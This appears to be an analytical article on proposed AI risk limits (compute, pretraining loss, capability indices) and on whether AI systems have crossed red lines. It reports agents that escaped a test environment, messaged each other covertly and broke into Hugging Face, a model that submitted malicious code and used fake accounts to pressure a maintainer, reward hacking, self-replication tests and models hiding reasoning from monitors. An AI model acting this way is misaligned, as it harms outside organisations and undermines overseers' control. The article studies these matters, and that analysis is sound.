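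The paper bases its cybercrime figures on an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90 per cent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The FBI's complaint centre recorded losses of $16.6 billion in 2024, about a thirtieth of the central estimate, but many victims never report their losses to it.

If AI raised cybercrime by 1 per cent, the extra harm would be $5 billion a year on the central estimate, $1 billion at the bottom of the interval and $166 million on the FBI's count. California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, so a regulator who borrowed that figure could reach opposite verdicts on the same model, depending on the baseline. The comparison would be loose, though, because the Californian law counts damage from a single incident, while the central estimate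 of $500 billion covers a whole year and includes what people spend on defence.

Anterola and colleagues draw their evidence of what models can do from tests in a practice corporate network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. They then have to assume how success there carries over to real companies. They describe their attack volumes, success rates and exposure multipliers as illustrative assumptions, for experts and incident data to replace later. Their cyber estimates therefore show how a regulator could calculate a limit, but give little reason to adopt any particular one.

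For biological weapons, they applied the same method and concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a number. Cybercrime happens every day and its losses can be added up, whereas serious attempts at biological attack are very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that two groups a year try to start a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the expected toll is 2,000 deaths a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the toll is 20. Nobody has data that could show which chance is closer to the truth, and the trial with novices in a working laboratory could not even establish whether AI helped or hindered them. The exercise still has some value because it identifies which missing evidence matters most.

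An average can also hide the kind of harm people fear most. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand thefts of $1 million each, which insurers can handle, or from a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, from which a country might not recover. Koessler and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a risk threshold as the probability of a stated amount of harm, so a regulator can set a much stricter limit for the disaster than for the thefts.

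### Training compute

A limit on training compute requires none of these guesses. Training a large language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each fragment of text, so a model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion fragments needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. An inspector can check a developer's reported figure against the hardware. A data centre with 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about 52 days to train this model. If the developer reports far fewer operations but kept the chips busy for six months, the inspector can ask what else the chips were doing.

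Compute is almost the only measure a government can act on before a dangerous model exists, because the developer can forecast how much a training run will use.

The invented model above would exceed the European Union's line of 10^25 operations but not the American one of 10^26. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above its line could pose risks to society as a whole, and requires the provider to assess and reduce them, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The order set a lower figure of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a small model of that type might be more dangerous than a large one of another kind. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53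 and New York's RAISE Act have since used 10^26 to decide which developers have safety duties, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

These limits all pick out models that deserve attention, without forbidding anything. A crude measure may be good enough for that, because the developer of a wrongly flagged model only has some extra paperwork to do, whereas it could lose a product if the model were wrongly banned.

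Limits on computing power weaken over time because developers keep learning to do more with the same computation. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated that the efficiency of training methods was improving about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10^26 operations to train would need only about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later. It would then fall below both the American and the European thresholds while being just as capable.

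In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they came out, and 机器之心 reports that many of them took far less than 10^26. Outsiders had generally guessed too high. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier in future without any training run above 10^26 operations, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

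A government could lower the line as methods improve. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been asking for American laws to lower theirs tenfold, to 10^25 operations. But if methods improve sixfold a year, that cut makes up for only about 15 months of progress, and lawmakers often take longer than that to pass an amendment. If they wrote an automatic sixfold yearly cut into the law, the American line would fall below 10^23 within four years. It would then cover a repeat of GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 operations in 2020 and which hardly anyone would now call dangerous. A compute threshold treats old and new methods alike, even though they can produce very different models with the same amount of computation.

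Developers can also move computation elsewhere, for instance by having a large model write training material for a small one. Lawmakers must then decide which model's total should include that work. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need so much for experiments, producing data and reinforcement learning. This is a reason to focus more on a company's total computing power, as some proposals for slowing AI down do, and less on how much it uses in one training run.

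### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

A compute threshold does not account for better training methods, but these methods do improve how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using how well models predict text as a shared measure of progress across the industry.

If a pretrained network assigns probability p to the fragment that comes next in a text, its error, or loss, on that fragment is −ln p. The loss is 0.69 when p is 50 per cent, 2.3 when it is 10 per cent, and zero when it is 100 per cent. The network's pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over many fragments that were not in its training data.

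OpenAI measured its models' prediction error on text from its own codebase. GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The company's latest public model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 0.761, and a model it had not released by November scored 0.732. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct fragment a typical probability of 37 per cent and the unreleased model gave it 48 per cent. The gain seems modest for such a large difference in ability because models could already predict the easy fragments in 2022. Much of the remaining error depends on understanding what the programmer was trying to do.

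Pachocki chose this number for several reasons. Models soon reach the top score on an ordinary benchmark, after which it can't distinguish between them, but their loss can keep falling. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, which is useful if that stage is risky. He also believes that surprising new abilities come mainly from progress in prediction, so a fall in loss may give warning of abilities that nobody has written a test for.

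He proposed "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people got better at understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone for that improvement would have to be concrete, and his example is a replacement for today's method of monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he wrote, adding that developers may not be testing for them today. The position of the limit is therefore a guess. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and nobody had predicted that this would happen there rather than at 0.80 or 0.72. A round figure such as 0.70 might serve as a Schelling focal point because rivals could all recognise it, but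 nobody has shown that a model at 0.69 is more dangerous than one at 0.71.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are not very worried by this. They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and think AI progress is already too fast for existing safety measures. On that view, the limit should be roughly where the best models are now, so nobody needs to know what happens at 0.70. Someone who thinks today's pace is safe would need a better reason to set the limit at the current level.

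### Why the loss fell faster in 2026

How soon a limit would start to bind depends on how quickly the loss is falling. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In OpenAI's figures, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

Starting from the November model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate and 0.68 in four. At the old rate, it would need almost a year and a half to reach 0.70 and well over two years to reach 0.68. At the new rate, then, a company agreeing to a limit at 0.70 would be giving up its next model, rather than one more than a year away.

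The acceleration could mean that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research, but there is a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to make its pretraining runs larger, then solved the problem early in 2026 and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the loss fell quickly because the company was catching up, and the fall should slow again.

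The older figures fit this account well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training. Both explanations could be true, and a few months of data from one company are not enough to separate them.

The bend might also be partly due to how OpenAI took its measurements, a possibility that Mowshowitz says the philosopher Toby Ord raised. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out text. Ord pointed out that recent models train more heavily on code, which could make them look better on a test made of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the change.

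Other measures of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, show no comparable break, which is puzzling for anyone who wants to use loss as a measure of danger. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers offered a hypothesis on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until somebody explains the gap, a sevenfold acceleration in loss can't be read as a sevenfold acceleration in what models can do.

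The gap is also a problem for a different proposal from Anterola and colleagues, which deals with AI that automates AI research. They would measure the rate of AI progress, establish its normal trend and check whether a new model breaks that trend. They did not try to calculate expected harm because this kind of AI has no single route to harm. They believe their approach would cover what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all worried about. But in 2026 the answer would have depended on which measure was used, because OpenAI's loss broke its trend and the capabilities index did not.

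### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan replied to Pachocki twelve days later and published Anthropic's loss figures. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most obvious is that pretraining loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. His figures show that reinforcement learning has greatly improved models' abilities while barely changing their pretraining loss. The ability scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

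| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different text and in different units, so the Claude losses can be compared only with one another. The pattern is the same within each company. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's description of loss as "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A low loss is good evidence that a model is capable, but a high loss doesn't show that it is weak.

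In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit based on pretraining loss. He used 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its pretraining loss and release date. At the same loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models' scores rose by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52 per cent of the progress would have continued with loss held constant (95 per cent interval 35 to 75 per cent).

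If that result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov is unsure about, a limit on loss would at best halve the speed of progress. Companies that could no longer improve their pretraining would put more money and talent into everything else, so the true figure could well be higher than 52 per cent. But later training may bring diminishing returns if the underlying network never improves. Ivanov also found that the result hardly changed when he measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture of other texts, which makes Ord's worry about code somewhat less pressing.

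Pachocki himself listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his idea, and he wanted the limits to use other measurements as well. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained networks are already good enough for later training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways around the limit. In their view, this omission makes the proposal incomplete, but they still support it because companies that had accepted one real limit could add others. Their position is reasonable as long as nobody treats the first limit as sufficient.

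### Can companies game the number?

Even if everyone agreed on a loss limit of 0.70, the companies would have to measure loss in the same way, and at present they do not. Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic's software splits text into more fragments per word than OpenAI's. Each fragment is shorter and easier to guess, so an Anthropic model has a lower loss per fragment and would seem closer to the limit than an equally good OpenAI model.

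Several OpenAI employees replied that they had not made a detailed proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right that it is easy. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same 1,000-character passage. If one divides the passage into 250 fragments and the other into 320, they score 0.8 and 0.625 per fragment, but both score 0.2 per character. Ivanov corrected for this in a similar way across his 19 models. Larsen and colleagues add that an independent body could quite easily put together a common set of texts for every company. Part of Davidmanheim's complaint, though, was that OpenAI was responsible for proposing a fair rule in the first place.

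Deliberate distortion is harder to deal with. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it assigns a probability of zero to every fragment containing a Z and −ln 0 is infinite.

An auditor would spot that at once, but a developer could do something similar on a smaller scale. For example, it could train a model to give one fragment in every hundred a probability of one in a million instead of 40 per cent. The average loss would rise by about 0.13, almost as much as the whole improvement from GPT-4.5 to OpenAI's November model, and the developer might be able to undo the damage in later training.

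A company could also raise its loss without cheating. Kaplan lists ordinary technical choices that do this without making the finished product worse, such as changing how the training program reduces the size of its adjustments towards the end of pretraining, or training the network partly for something other than predicting the next fragment. A company under a limit would have a strong reason to prefer these choices, because customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss and a higher one costs the company almost nothing. By contrast, it could lower its score on a broad index of abilities only by selling a worse product or lying about the one it has.

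Auditors could reduce the problem by reading the training code and data, and by giving a suspicious model some extra training to see whether hidden ability comes back. Larsen and colleagues expect that auditors would notice the worst abuses and could tighten the rules over time. They concede that when a company adopts a new training method for good reasons, it may be unclear whether that counts as gaming. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to manipulate than most of the alternatives. Kaplan's point about customers is a good reply to that. A determined company might find it difficult to fool an auditor about either number, but it could distort only one of them without giving up much.

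### Would the limit make training more dangerous?

Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining might lead to worse models, because companies would take smaller, cheaper networks and put them through far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, intense training will strengthen the wrong behaviour. A model may learn to pursue a high score instead of doing the task as intended. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links some recent alignment incidents to faulty environments.

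As evidence, he compared four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. The models with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19, followed by Sonnet 5.5 with 3.10, Opus 5.5 with 2.79 and the largest, Fable 5.2, with 2.67.

Kaplan rightly calls this preliminary. The comparison covers only four models, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, so it may have behaved well because of the audit. The comparison suggests that a better pretrained network helps, which is half of his argument, but it does not show what happens when a company gives a weaker network much more reinforcement learning, as he predicts companies would do under a limit.

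OpenAI fears the opposite danger, that a network that is better at prediction can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, leaving less for people who monitor that reasoning to read. OpenAI found that its models can do a wider range of tasks this way as the loss falls. Pachocki therefore expects today's methods of checking models to get worse as the loss approaches 0.70, which is a large part of his case for stopping before it gets there. Kaplan accepts the finding and says that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 has more control than earlier models over what it writes in its reasoning. But he argues that the models used as monitors will improve along with the models they watch. They may, but a stronger monitor is of limited use if a model no longer writes out its reasoning.

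Pachocki would restrain pretraining because it makes models harder to monitor, while Kaplan is more worried about what companies would do instead. A company could settle part of this disagreement by training a small network heavily and a large one lightly until both were equally capable, then comparing how they behave and how much of their reasoning a monitor can follow. The results would help decide which stage of training most needs a limit.

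A limit on loss would also let companies keep inventing better methods, as long as they didn't use them in a large run. The unused discoveries would accumulate, and Larsen and colleagues warn that a thief could steal them, or that a company could advance suddenly once the limit was lifted or broken. They reply that the delay would still provide more time, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict the research as well.

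### A combination of measures

Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning. To cover what it leaves out, he would add a broad score for what the finished model can do and direct tests of whether it can escape monitoring. He would also track how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far people are still involved in it. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees, because the models most likely to speed up research are ones the companies have not released. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit such evaluators.

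Combining these measures makes sense because they become available at different times. Before training, a developer knows how much compute it will use. It learns the model's loss when pretraining ends and the model's abilities some time after that. Expected harm comes last, since it depends on who will get to use the model. A government could use a compute threshold to decide which developers have to report, and an unexpectedly low loss to decide which models need more thorough tests before anyone uses them. It would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable in order to judge the results, but it could act on the earlier measures while its estimates of harm were poor.

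Adding measures makes a limit harder to evade but also harder to agree on. With four measures, negotiators can dispute each one, and a company that is over the limit on one will cite the measures it meets.

Even a perfect number would only fix the point where developers have to stop, and they would also need to know when they may resume. Pachocki's milestone for resuming, a better way of monitoring models, is much vaguer than his loss of 0.70. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and he doubts anybody will soon. If he is right, developers who reached a common limit would have to either stop for a very long time or accept weak evidence, and stopping would delay the most valuable product they had ever planned.

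## Have AI systems already crossed dangerous lines?

Today's models have not reached OpenAI's proposed limit, but AI systems may already have crossed some of the lines that scientists have set out. Several of these lines appear in a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, were among those who signed. The signatories wanted to rule out AI systems that can copy or improve themselves unless people explicitly approve and help, and systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm. They also wrote that no system should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

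The statement did not specify any tests, so people have had to decide afterwards what counts as crossing a line. The evidence varies widely from one line to the next.

### Help with biological weapons

The Beijing line covers help to anyone who might design a weapon, while the companies' thresholds mostly concern novices. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In July 2025 the company began treating new models as if they had reached it, starting with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. In August Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model had reached an early warning level set below the company's threshold.

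None of the three had shown that a model had crossed the line. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes OpenAI admitting at one launch that it did "not have definitive evidence" of such help to novices. Anthropic later called this uncertainty a zone of ambiguity.

A company's decision to add safeguards also reveals little about how dangerous it thinks the model is. Suppose the safeguards cost $10 million and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage. They are worth adding if the chance of such an attack is above 1 in 10,000. A company that put the chance at 1 in 1,000 would therefore make the same decision as one that put it at 1 in 2.

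The direct evidence is mixed. Models outscore most virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but in the 2025 wet-lab trial, novices with AI completed the core tasks no more often than novices without it. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about models from late 2026.

Chemical weapons get less attention, although the companies' thresholds usually cover them. *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* accuses the companies of ignoring them, and quotes Anthropic's explanation that it focuses mainly on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. A reader replied that no chatbot can supply restricted ingredients, specialised equipment or the practical skill needed to survive the work. The reader cited Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that had spent about $30 million building and equipping a factory before it released nerve gas on the Tokyo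 subway in 1995, killing 13 people. The post's author answered that the equipment costs a small group only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The reader replied that such a budget might pay for an assassination but not for mass casualties.

Aum's experience supports the reader's point about the cost of a large attack. But it is a single case from long before anyone could ask a chatbot for help, and neither side offered a test of what a novice can do with a current model.

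The leading models may therefore have crossed the line for biological weapons, though the public evidence is inconclusive. For now, developers rely on filters and restricted access, but neither would work on an equally capable model if its developer published the weights.

### Cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a practice corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the full attack. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the full attack soon afterwards.

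The practice network was easier than a real one because nobody was watching for intruders and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that all 32 steps are independent and equally hard. A model that finishes in three attempts out of ten must succeed at each step about 96 per cent of the time. If defenders also had a 5 per cent chance of catching it at each step, it would go undetected through all 32 steps only 19 per cent of the time, and its overall success rate would fall from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent.

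In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still chose the targets and approved the important steps, so the AI did not carry out the attacks on its own.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and, on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack it. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, who found it "quite mind-blowing that all of this happened autonomously".

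This is strong evidence that models can attack more than undefended practice networks. It is still uncertain whether they could cause the serious losses that the Beijing statement describes. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which suggests that he did not think the agents of that summer could. But the line requires only serious losses, and an intruder with a company's internal credentials can often cause those if it tries. On ability alone, AI systems have probably crossed the line on cyberattacks.

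### Acting against instructions

In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell told a US Senate committee that AI systems should have an off switch, which operators would have to use if a system broke into other computers or copied itself. Either act would cross this line, however little damage it caused. AI systems crossed it several times in 2026.

The Hugging Face incident began as a routine test at OpenAI. The agents had to solve "capture the flag" problems, in which a player breaks into a simulated system to retrieve hidden data. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some safeguards so the results would reflect the models' true capabilities, and it ran the agents in an environment that was meant to be cut off from the internet. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. The research model was responsible for most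 of what happened.

Muncaster (2026) reports in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World* that in May, agents running on the research model found a way to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. A security investigation that OpenAI opened on 5 July happened to wipe the messages, but the team did not know that the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board. Agents that were stuck on their problems asked others for help, and they began to divide up the work and sometimes called themselves a "swarm" or "collective". They then attacked outside services unrelated to the test.

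For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what the agents had done. Muncaster reports that they counted 1,206 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that over 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents reached internal data and credentials at Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that they had also got into other companies' services (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services*). Amodei writes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack*, reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its systems. If so, "minimal" may understate the damage to the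 company. Hugging Face used its own AI systems to detect the break-in and to reconstruct more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions within hours, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained*.

OpenAI blamed four patterns of behaviour. The agents looked for ways to score well without solving the problem as intended, kept going when a task seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted one another's goals. An AI system can do all of this without aiming to harm anybody. An agent that has learned to finish its task almost regardless of the consequences may treat getting past a security barrier as part of the task.

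The UK institute had a similar incident the same month. It gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag problem on a simulated network, with the model's usual cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

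The maintainer did not accept the code. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that the institute noticed the problem on 28 July, when its security team saw data leaving a test system. The institute reviewed 122 runs involving several models and found 19 unauthorised actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled them. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls the incident serious, although it caused no real-world harm.

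Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the real internet. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Most of those runs probably gave the model no opportunity to break in, so the rate of four in 481 million doesn't show how often models do it when they can. When the institute left internet access on, Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs.

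One of the two main arguments for not counting these incidents is that people were responsible for them. Cris Thomas, a security advocate at the software company Semgrep, told Muncaster that people had designed OpenAI's experiment, lowered the guardrails and kept it running after warning signs appeared. He is right about who was responsible, but the line is about what AI systems do, so a system that breaks into a company has crossed it even if careless people made that possible.

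The other argument is that the models thought everything was simulated. A model that attacks someone it believes is imaginary has made a factual mistake, which is different from ignoring a limit. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines this argument by replaying the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

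The targets in the replays were in fact simulated, so the model had reached a true conclusion by bad reasoning. This makes it harder to know what it would have done if it had been sure the people were real. But a model that readily persuades itself that real people are simulated is dangerous even if it would never knowingly attack a real person. AI systems have crossed this line more clearly than the other four.

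### Self-replication

In December 2024, nine months after the Beijing statement, Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They tested two models with public weights, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and the 72-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They gave each model software for running commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine. In a 2025 follow-up, the group reported success with 11 of 32 AI systems, including one small enough to run on a personal computer.

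These trials left out most of what would make self-replication dangerous. The model's weights were already on the computer, the computer had room for a second copy, and nobody tried to stop the copying. The models did more than an ordinary installation program, which can also copy files and start another program, because they had to work out the steps and deal with errors themselves. But they didn't have to steal anything, pay for anything or hide.

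In April 2025 the UK institute published RepliBench, a set of tests covering the missing parts. It divides replication into four tasks: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out of the developer's computers, setting up the copy elsewhere, and keeping it running for a long time. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that mark in nine families. Models could rent computers from a cloud company and copy weights past simple security, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving rapidly.

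By the end of 2025, the institute reported that the success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5 per cent in 2023 to about 60 per cent. Two months later, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's automated autonomy tests that they were no longer useful for ruling out the next danger level, according to a company report quoted in *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*. In the Hugging Face incident that followed, agents used several of the skills needed for replication. They kept an operation going for days, restored their communications after losing them, and used credentials that other companies had left exposed.

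Size is still a practical obstacle for the most capable models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Holding it in memory requires at least six data-centre chips with 180 gigabytes each, and the chips' owner would probably notice a bill or a slowdown. Small models are much easier to hide, but they are less able to sustain themselves.

Whether AI systems have crossed this line therefore depends on what replication means. In 2024, some could make a running copy of themselves on a suitable computer. The public evidence does not show that any frontier model can take its own weights, escape and keep itself running when people want to switch it off. Pan and colleagues' title is accurate about copying but misleading about this second ability, which is the one most supporters of the red line fear.

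### AI that improves AI

The Beijing statement's line on improvement explicitly includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability. AI systems now do a good deal of the work of creating their successors, so whether they have crossed this line depends on how much human approval and assistance they still need.

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks on it, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

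METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was that scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but was very uncertain about that figure.

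Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automation. METR's estimate is almost exactly a doubling, with a confidence interval that extends well above and below that, so small choices in wording can decide whether the threshold counts as crossed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Anthropic's wording counts the whole increase, but a company that counted only AI's share would be further from the threshold.

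Anthropic's public and private accounts of the speed-up differed slightly. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in August the company publicly called it significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

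METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, went further and said that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

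AI systems have probably not crossed the line as the scientists in Beijing wrote it. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life". People still choose the research directions and approve the training runs. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen" across the industry, but he did not say that the full process had arrived. Anthropic may well have reached its own threshold, however, which depends only on speed.

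### Disputes about the facts

Some of the disagreement over these lines comes from missing evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the information could help other AI developers move faster. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might hold progress back. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study at all, but wants Congress to obtain the full version.

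The evidence METR could publish supports a range of answers. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is only 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models. Possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier results or that Anthropic's competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica still considers the central finding significant.

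Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in speed. The unreleased models that METR saw make that reading much harder to defend. Even well-informed forecasters had expected less. Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

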